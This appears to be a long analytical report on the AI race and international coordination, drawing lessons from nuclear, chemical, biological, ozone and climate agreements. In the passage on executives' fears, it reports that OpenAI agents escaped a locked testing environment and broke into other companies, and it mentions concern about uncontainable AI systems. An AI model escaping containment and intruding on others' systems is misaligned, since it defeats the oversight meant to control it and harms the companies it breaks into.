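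Those figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. Gan's more useful result separates two causes of the extra risk from racing. Each laboratory wants to be first, and each bears only part of the danger its own speed adds. By Gan's averaged estimate, the desire to be first accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%.

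A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. Safety audits without a limit on speed don't slow the race. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. In theory, if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, releases come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals read whatever is published.

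*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such races by putting participants in charge of competing companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with language models, describes the rules. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, but each unsafe move adds to the chance that the company will lose everything it has earned. A race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. The human participants took their rival's previous move into account, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. This is consistent with how the laggard behaves in Roussel and colleagues' model. However, each company risked only its own earnings, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether people would hold back from a catastrophe that they shared.

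### Five conditions for a tragedy

The most pessimistic account starts from working hours. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would work 15 hours a week. American output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, yet annual hours per worker fell by only about a fifth between 1929 and 2000. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, suggests that a firm which turned its gains into leisure would lose customers to firms that used theirs to produce more. Dasdan's paper, which first appeared in December 2025, argues that AI development has the same structure. It is a tragedy if five conditions hold:

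1. Several independent actors make their own decisions.
2. Each can hold back or seek an advantage, and those who seek an advantage harm the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all held back than if nobody did.
5. Obstacles such as secrecy, or the lack of a common authority, make agreements hard to enforce.

The third and fourth conditions together are enough to guarantee that a single round of the game has only one equilibrium, in which nobody holds back. Earlier versions of the paper claimed that the result held only under these conditions. The November 2026 revision corrects this. Among unequal players, everyone can end up racing even if one of them would have preferred to hold back with the others, as with the sceptical state and its worried rival above.

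Players who meet repeatedly have a way out. They can cooperate until somebody catches a cheat, and stop cooperating for good after that. Dasdan proves that this arrangement holds when

(1 − δ)*G* ≤ δψ*v*.

*G* is the immediate gain from cheating, *v* is how much better mutual restraint is than mutual racing, and ψ is the chance of catching a cheat. δ measures how much the next round matters compared with this one, from 0 (not at all) to nearly 1 (almost as much). In the prisoner's dilemma above, *G* is 1 and *v* is 3, so δ must be at least 0.25 if cheats are always caught and at least about 0.77 if they are caught one time in ten.

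Governments that expect to deal with each other for decades could meet either requirement. But if cheating once could bring a permanent lead, there might be no later round in which to punish the cheat, and δ would be close to zero. Whether an advantage in AI lasts is therefore crucial. Dasdan does not measure δ or ψ.

Dasdan also doesn't claim to have proved that AI meets the third and fourth conditions. The case for the third is that the first company to build advanced AI may capture the whole market, while a company that holds back as others race becomes obsolete. A likely winner might then prefer the race, in which case the fourth condition would not hold. Dasdan replies that a catastrophe would hit the winner too, that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that rivals may soon copy or steal the winning technology.

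These are good reasons to prefer mutual restraint, but two of them weaken the third condition. If the winner suffers the catastrophe and its lead doesn't last, racing alone is also worth less. In the two-state game, raising *p* in this way turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Dasdan accepts that AI may be a problem of this kind, and cites a model by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation. According to Dasdan, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models the race as a prisoner's dilemma under only some assumptions and as a coordination game under the others.

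Dasdan's "Tragedy Index" shouldn't carry much weight. It scores AI governance at 3,981 and climate change and nuclear rivalry at 1,000 each. But Dasdan personally assigned the underlying grades, on a scale where each grade counts ten times as much as the one below, and the gap in scores comes from a total difference of three grades across five conditions.

### Is coordination easier than people suppose?

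Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks people accept the arms-race story too readily. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei are all supposedly trapped in the race, yet all four say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. If they decided together to pause, Grace doubts they would fail to win over the other people they needed, or to work out how to check on one another. China's leader would have to agree too, but Grace sees no sign that the four have made a serious effort to persuade him.

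Grace's challenge usefully corrects the models, which assume fixed payoffs. The people who run the leading companies can talk to each other, make promises and ask governments to change the rules.

Readers of the forum copy, *An easy coordination problem*, offered several explanations for the lack of a deal. One is that most of these executives depend on investors and boards, who support them as long as they deliver progress in AI and might replace them if they stopped. Another reader added that companies are partly autonomous, so their heads control them less than they like people to think. Executives may also overestimate their own chances of winning, a bias that has helped start conventional wars.

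Some of the replies concern what the executives want. Two companies that could each be sure of half the world's resources might prefer a gamble in which each has a 49% chance of taking everything and there is a 2% chance that the world is destroyed. If they regarded destruction as no worse than losing, they would only need to value having everything slightly more than twice as much as having half. Fear for safety can also drive a race. If Anthropic were nearly certain that an AI built by xAI would turn against people, it might want to build one first, even at a 50% risk that its own AI would do the same. The argument for keeping a national lead is similar.

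Another reader thought the four would stop only if they became afraid. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment and broke into at least two other companies, according to Axios. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Amodei published his plan for slowing AI down in September, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced their support. All four had publicly backed slowing down within six months of Grace's post, which suggests that the main difficulty was not getting them to agree in principle.

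Acting on it has been harder. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to only the first of three steps, which gives outside evaluators lasting access to the company, much like an employee's. That access would help verify a limit on speed but would not impose one. The second step, common limits among companies in democracies, requires the other companies' cooperation, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. The third step also requires the cooperation of authoritarian governments. Karpf adds that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. A limit that kept every company in its current position would protect Anthropic's lead, so the companies behind it would have the most reason to refuse.

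## What nuclear, biological and chemical arms control shows

In 1946, the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, a far greater lead than Anthropic has today. It offered to give the bomb up if the rest of the world accepted controls, but the offer failed. States have since agreed on limits for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, with very uneven results. Their record is the best evidence of what rivals can do about a technology that each fears in the other's hands.

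### The plan for a single owner of atomic energy

Scientists worried about a nuclear arms race before anyone had built an atomic bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the problem with Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944. After the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, governments took up the problem too, and in December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that ideas that would normally have looked naive became official American policy.

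In March 1946, American experts reported that they saw no prospect of security in a ban on atomic weapons that relied only on "inspection and similar police-like methods", as quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*. The same plants could make fuel for power stations or explosive for bombs, so inspectors would have had to guess what the owners intended. The experts were consultants to a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, led them, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied the main idea. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own or run all the dangerous activities, starting with the uranium. Under their plan, only the Authority could lawfully run such a plant, so anyone else's would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for.

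Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the UN commission on 14 June. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change was to add punishment for violators, which the consultants had not mentioned because they didn't want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a penalty. Baruch wanted no veto to protect violators because there would be no time to argue. In his speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

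Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the bomb and only then discuss how to check on one another. He also refused to give up the veto.

The order of steps mattered because whichever side moved first would be vulnerable. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and handed over its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Americans were sending their soldiers home and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. The Soviets knew that most UN members sided with Washington, so they relied on the veto to avoid being outvoted.

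The commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Better terms would probably not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that in November 1946 Stalin approved adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposal. But he had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They also warn against concluding too much from the outcome of a single case.

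The dispute over the order of steps could easily recur with AI. A country that is behind will be reluctant to freeze its work and admit inspectors while the leader keeps its best models, and the leader will not give up its advantage in return for a promise. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than one powerful monopoly. Nuclear weapons did eventually come under roughly this kind of enforcement, though it took another two decades.

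### The bargain that kept most countries from building the bomb

The UN commission dissolved in 1952, and in 1957 states set up the much weaker IAEA, which owned no mines or bomb plants. The agency promoted civilian nuclear energy and checked that countries were not diverting material to weapons. Most of its inspection work now comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bargain between two classes of state. The five that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, but promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civilian nuclear material. In return, they could have nuclear power and get help developing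 it.

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil.

Not all of the credit belongs to the treaty. Kennedy was giving a warning, not a careful forecast, and many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. But the treaty probably helped, because inspections could reassure a country that its neighbours were also forgoing the bomb, and players in a stag hunt need this kind of reassurance to cooperate.

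Iraq worked secretly on a nuclear bomb in the 1980s while it was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some of the work took place at a site that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited, but they checked only the material that Iraq had declared. The scale of the programme emerged after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA responded in 1997 with stronger inspection rules, the Additional Protocol, but countries can choose whether to accept them.

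Inspection worked in North Korea, where IAEA samples showed in 1992 that the country had probably made more plutonium than it had admitted. North Korea then threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which any member may do with three months' notice. It stayed under a deal with the United States, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Better inspectors might have caught Iraq's nuclear program earlier, but they could not have stopped North Korea, because its government did not fear the consequences enough to give up the bomb.

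The other complaint is that the treaty permanently divides states by whether they happened to have nuclear weapons when it was written. India, which never joined, has long called it discriminatory, and the five recognised powers still have their weapons more than half a century after promising to negotiate disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes how bitter the disagreements have become. Many states wanted the conference, held in New York in April and May, to express concern that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Iran replied that two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Israel, had attacked its nuclear sites even though they were under IAEA safeguards. The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed text, and its president called the result "disastrous for this regime".

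An AI agreement that let today's leaders keep the most capable systems and forbade everyone else to build them would face the same complaint as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would need to offer the other countries something in return, as the treaty offered help with civilian nuclear power. It would also have to persuade governments that letting inspectors into their data centres would not help a rival choose targets.

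### Two bans, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that it has 189 parties but no independent inspection body. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and signed it, then set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise but was part of a secret weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

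States spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. AI companies have similar reasons to dislike inspectors, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

The Biological Weapons Convention may have done some good. Governments that never wanted germ weapons can cite it, and it makes being caught with them more damaging. But it required little change from the United States, which had already ended its offensive programme in 1969, partly because officials thought the weapons had little military use. The Soviet Union, the state that wanted them most, violated the convention.

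The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a much better record. Members declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watch. The inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants. By July 2023, members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice, though no member did so in the convention's first quarter-century. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, wants an AI treaty to include the same power, for investigating suspected secret data centres.

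The total covers only what members declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. UN and OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017. The convention took most of a large arsenal away from a government in the middle of a civil war, but did not end that government's use of chemical weapons.

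States accepted inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty but not under the biological one, partly because a chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material and large plants, whereas a germ culture grows from a tiny sample in equipment that also makes vaccines. Chemical companies also worked with negotiators on rules that protected trade secrets, and the main American industry association supported the chemical treaty. Inspection can therefore work in a privately owned industry, though private ownership makes the companies' cooperation very valuable.

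Training a leading AI model takes large numbers of expensive chips, so a big project is more like a chemical arsenal. The finished model and new training methods are closer to a germ culture, because a thief can copy the model and a new method can fit in a short document.

### What the United States and the Soviet Union learned to count

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, in the SALT talks. They froze the number of missile launchers and checked on each other by satellite, with no inspectors on the ground. The agreements did not shrink the arsenals, but ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* counts them as a success because they showed that bitter rivals could cooperate and they prepared the way for later cuts.

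Those cuts needed closer inspection. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Each side's inspectors watched the destruction and kept a permanent post outside one of the other's missile plants. The START treaty of 1991 cut long-range weapons, and New START followed in 2010. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has around 12,000 today.

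Negotiators made nuclear treaties verifiable by limiting things that inspectors could count. New START counted every bomber as carrying one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. The rule was inaccurate, but both sides could check it. A threshold based on the computing power used to train an AI system would also be easier to check than one based on danger, but computing power is an inaccurate measure of danger.

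Almost all of this has now gone. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid the conflict over Ukraine, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. *The Aftermath* adds that budget cuts have left the US government with fewer people to negotiate or run a successor. NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, warns that the two sides have also lost information about each other's forces and an established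 channel for talks, so each is more likely to plan for the worst.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but contained no steps toward limits. It also set no timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) explains that China has always rejected three-way talks on cuts because its arsenal is much smaller. TRT World puts China's arsenal at around 600 warheads and growing by roughly 100 a year, against more than 10,500 for the United States and Russia together. Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will give up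 2,000 weapons. He called that "a hard thing". The leading and trailing powers still disagree about who should move first, as they did over the Baruch Plan eighty years ago. However, Xi's statement before the summit made one small change by leaving out China's usual condition that the others make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

The Cold War treaties show that rivals with little trust can limit their most important weapons and let each other's inspectors in, but also that such limits can disappear when relations worsen. If a pause in AI development collapsed after an unrelated dispute, both sides could end up racing again, with more chips than before.

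### How well the comparison fits AI

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a cheat needs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Tonnes of chemicals and a plant | A laboratory and a small sample | Many advanced chips, or a stolen model |
| Civilian uses of the technology | Power and medicine | A large industry | Medicine and farming | Most kinds of intellectual work |
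| Main developers | States | States | States | Private companies |
| Benefit of having more | Levels off | Limited | Limited | No known ceiling |

The biggest difficulty is AI's civilian value. Zaidi and Dafoe note that in the 1940s nobody knew what atomic energy was worth economically, whereas AI is already a major industry. Nuclear inspectors also benefit from the gap between civilian and military enrichment levels. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to about 5%, while bombs generally use about 90%, so a state can have nuclear power while staying well below the level used in bombs. Scher observes that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful. A limit on AI would therefore sacrifice some real benefits, unless developers found a way to separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones.

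The last row of the table may be just as important. Once a country can strike back after any attack, more bombs add little to its safety, so both superpowers could stop at a fixed number without fearing defeat. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which more AI capability would add little. If a lead in AI keeps bringing advantages, a country slightly behind has reason to fear a freeze, and one ahead has reason to keep going.

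The number of actors is less discouraging. With so few leading developers, an early agreement might look more like a treaty between Washington and Moscow than a convention with 189 parties. But AI companies catch up with each other in months, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb, even with the help of spies. Without some control over chips, which Scher thinks are made in about three factories, the group of leading developers would not stay small for long.

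The objection that arms control is too slow is harder to dismiss. Thirty years passed between the signing of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the destruction of the last declared stocks, and an agreement on AI might have to work within a year or two. But governments have sometimes moved much faster. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications line, then agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere after less than two weeks of talks. They had been discussing a test ban for years, so most of the technical work was ready when their leaders wanted a deal.

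Two differences from nuclear weapons favour an agreement on AI. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that the great powers' interests were less directly opposed than in 1946 and that the powers knew much more about each other. The first point has looked weaker since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Scher, like Miotti, points out that an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger its owner too. Most governments do not yet believe this, but if they did, an AI agreement would be easier to keep than any of the nuclear ones, because they would see cheating as suicidal.

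### Does it take a catastrophe?

Chesterman thinks that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". The First World War produced the League of Nations, and the Second produced the United Nations. The IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the modern taboo against chemical weapons owes much to the gas attacks in the trenches. Zaidi and Dafoe make the milder claim that a sense of rupture makes radical proposals politically possible. Chesterman thinks that AI is moving fast, and that there is no consensus about the danger and little will to act together.

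The record supports this only in part. A catastrophe is clearly not enough. After the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed, and the IAEA was not founded until 12 years after the bombings. After the gas attacks of the First World War, states banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925 but did not agree to abolish their stocks until 1993.

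States have not always needed a catastrophe to act, either. No major biological attack preceded the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1959, 12 countries agreed to keep military bases out of Antarctica and to let each other inspect their stations. In 1967, states banned nuclear weapons from orbit before anyone had put one there. Chesterman himself cites the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as an exception. The weapons bans in this group were easy to accept, however, because governments were giving up things they did not have or did not much want. States seem able to act before a disaster when they have little to give up, and a limit on advanced AI would require them to give up a great deal.

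A near miss may be enough to make governments cooperate. The Cuban missile crisis killed very few people, but it frightened the American and Soviet governments into the agreements of 1963. Chesterman notes that by mid-2026, there were signs that worries about cybersecurity after the release of Anthropic's Mythos model were changing governments' attitude to AI systems that nobody could contain. Waiting for something worse would be a poor strategy, since people might not get a chance to negotiate after losing control of a superintelligence.

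The alarm caused by a new weapon also fades. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the American administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control of nuclear weapons by mid-1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. The consultants who designed the plan for that control had started work only in January.

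## What ozone, climate and pandemic agreements show

Countries can need each other's help even when they don't threaten each other. No government acting alone can fully protect its people from skin cancer, drought or smallpox. States have phased out nearly all the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but the world emits more carbon dioxide than when governments first discussed cutting it. The economist Scott Barrett has a theory that explains both results.

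### Agreements that have to enforce themselves

Because there is no world government to make states sign treaties or punish them for leaving, Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which treaties could enforce themselves. In such a treaty, each member is better off staying than leaving, given how the others would respond if it left.

A simplified version of Barrett's model shows how demanding this is. Suppose 100 countries share a pollution problem. A country that cuts its pollution loses 10 points, and every country, including that one, gains 3. If all of them cut, each ends up 290 points ahead, but a country that cuts alone ends up 7 behind.

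Suppose some countries sign a treaty and then do whatever is best for the members as a group. Three members would not cut, because each would lose 10 points and gain only 9. Four members would cut, because each would lose 10 and gain 12. None of the four would leave, because the other three would then stop cutting and everyone would lose the benefit. But a fifth member would get 5 points by staying and 12 by leaving, because the other four would keep cutting. So only four of the 100 countries would stay in the treaty. All 100 could sign and threaten to stop cutting if anyone left, but nobody would believe them, because the remaining 99 would hurt themselves by stopping.

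Worldwide treaties tend to sustain themselves when countries have little to gain from them. If each cut brought every country only 0.11 points, a treaty among 100 countries could hold 91 members, but even with all 100 taking part, each would gain just 1 point. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) found that cooperation may fail among only three countries on some problems and succeed among 200 on others.

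This is discouraging for AI, where the gains from cooperation could be enormous. But a treaty needs only four members if only four countries can build the dangerous systems. Members can also change the incentives by rewarding countries that join or penalising those that don't, as members of the ozone agreement did.

### How states saved the ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. States agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

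The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, because the cuts would prevent so many skin cancers. Its position therefore resembled the case in the game of racing and restraint where a state does better to hold back regardless of what its rival does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

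The industry was also easy to deal with. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. They were also the best placed to make the replacements, so although a ban would end their CFC sales, it would create a market for their new products. According to Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, American compliance costs were close to the government's estimate.

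The first version of the Montreal Protocol was modest. Industrialised countries had to halve their production and use of five CFCs by 2000. Developing countries had ten extra years to meet each obligation (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*). Members then tightened the protocol repeatedly. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, counts seven adjustments and amendments by 1998.

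Two features of the protocol changed the incentives. Members could not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. From 1990, rich members also paid poorer members' costs of complying, through a fund that had received nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. India was planning to make and use more CFCs and initially refused to join, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. It joined in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to pay.

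A trade ban hurts outsiders more as more countries join the treaty. In the example of 100 countries, a country that joins loses 10 points and gains 3 from its own cut, a net loss of 7. If an outsider loses 0.2 points of trade for every member, it does better to stay out while the treaty has fewer than 35 members and to join once it has more than 35. Barrett notes that members of the Montreal Protocol never had to impose the ban. The threat was believable because the ban would also have stopped CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

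The protocol now has 198 parties, and they have phased out 99% of the chemicals it covers. The Ozone Secretariat expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. The ozone hole in a single year can be a poor guide to the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, but NOAA (2026), its American counterpart, reports that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA attributes this to unusually strong polar winds and says the hole would have been larger still without the phase-out. According to research covered in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), emissions from ozone-depleting chemicals used as industrial raw materials, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

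Some producers have cheated on the ozone agreement. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Monitors can detect a banned gas in the air even if nobody admits to making it, but in this case it took them years. A secret AI project releases nothing comparable, although a large one uses a lot of electricity.

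Scholars disagree about whether the treaty caused the success or only formalised what countries would have done anyway. Sunstein mostly credits American self-interest, and many countries did cut their CFCs voluntarily. But in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, Swanson and Mason (2002) compared the emissions they would expect with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. Barrett agrees that conditions were unusually favourable, but thinks the problem looks easy only in hindsight. The American government might have acted alone, but it is hard to see why India would have given up cheap refrigerants without the fund and the threat to its trade.

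### Why climate agreements achieved less

In 1988, a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. By 2004, emissions had risen 32%. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet the target, but Barrett reports that all four failed because each was tempted to free ride.

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set a greenhouse gas emissions limit for each industrialised country for 2008 to 2012, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels. Barrett judges climate treaties by whether they attract the countries that matter, make them comply and require large cuts, and thinks Kyoto failed on all three. The United States never ratified it. China and India joined but had no limits. Ukraine only had to stay at its 1990 level, though by 2005 its emissions had already fallen 55% with the collapse of Soviet industry.

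Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 25% above it. In 2011 Canada announced that it was leaving the agreement. The penalty for missing a target was weak. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to take part. The countries that stayed all met their targets on paper, some by buying credits from others.

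Stricter terms might not have helped the Kyoto Protocol, because they can drive countries away. After the United States refused to ratify it, Canada and Japan would join only if they received generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests, and those credits weakened the treaty further. A negotiator who wants strict limits on AI, tough penalties and the participation of every important country would face the same trade-off.

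The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels this year. That is 0.4% less than in 2025, partly because the Iran conflict has reduced oil use, but about two-thirds more than in 1990. Deforestation and other land-use changes bring the projected total to 43.3 billion tonnes, which would be the highest of any year, according to Katz-Rosene's *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2026).

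Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year in the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. The Paris Agreement may have helped, but much of the slowdown comes from solar and wind power and electric vehicles, which now meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. These technologies help with climate as the replacements for CFCs helped with ozone, because a country that saves money by building solar farms doesn't need a treaty to make it build them. Research that made safe AI cheaper or more useful than dangerous AI would help an AI agreement in the same way, and might reduce the need for one.

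Barrett would divide the climate problem into separate agreements for different gases and industries, each with whatever enforcement suits it. The Montreal Protocol supports this approach, since the CFCs it phased out also warm the planet. A study he cites found that by 2007 the protocol had cut greenhouse gases by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to. In 2016, its members extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but trap a lot of heat. States could likewise make separate agreements on AI in nuclear command, AI-assisted hacking and automated AI research, but they might settle only the easy questions.

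### Clubs with a price for staying out

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed that willing countries form a climate club. Members would set a minimum price on carbon emissions, such as $25 a tonne, and put the same tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff is meant to make staying out expensive, so it would not depend on how much carbon went into each product. In Nordhaus's model, a tariff of a few per cent is enough to attract a large, stable membership at a modest carbon price. But if the minimum price is $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff does not persuade every country to join.

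Barrett had already raised doubts about using trade in this way. A severe threat may be hard to believe, because cutting off trade also hurts the country that does it. Outsiders may also dispute the members' right to decide what outsiders should do, and retaliate. The closest thing to such a club today is the European Union's carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and a few other goods, which took full effect in January 2026. It mainly protects European producers from rivals who pay nothing for their emissions.

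Trade threats sometimes work between powerful economies. In 2002, the United States put tariffs on foreign steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on American products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Barrett argues that the threat worked because the Europeans had an interest in carrying it out, and their tariffs would have applied only to the United States. A threat to shut a country out of an AI agreement would need to be equally believable.

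### Smallpox, and what happened with COVID-19

Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the 20th century. In 1958, a Soviet health official, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it. The WHO began an intensive campaign in 1967 under an American doctor, D. A. Henderson. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States provided money and experts. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

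The smallpox campaign cost about $300 million, and once it was over, every country could stop vaccinating. As with the sea wall around Hirshleifer's island, no country gained by failing to do its part. Smallpox was also easy to find, because it caused an obvious rash and infected only humans. The campaign shows that enemies can work together when they want the same result, even if they deceive each other about other things. According to Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who later defected, the Soviet military was stockpiling smallpox as a weapon during the campaign.

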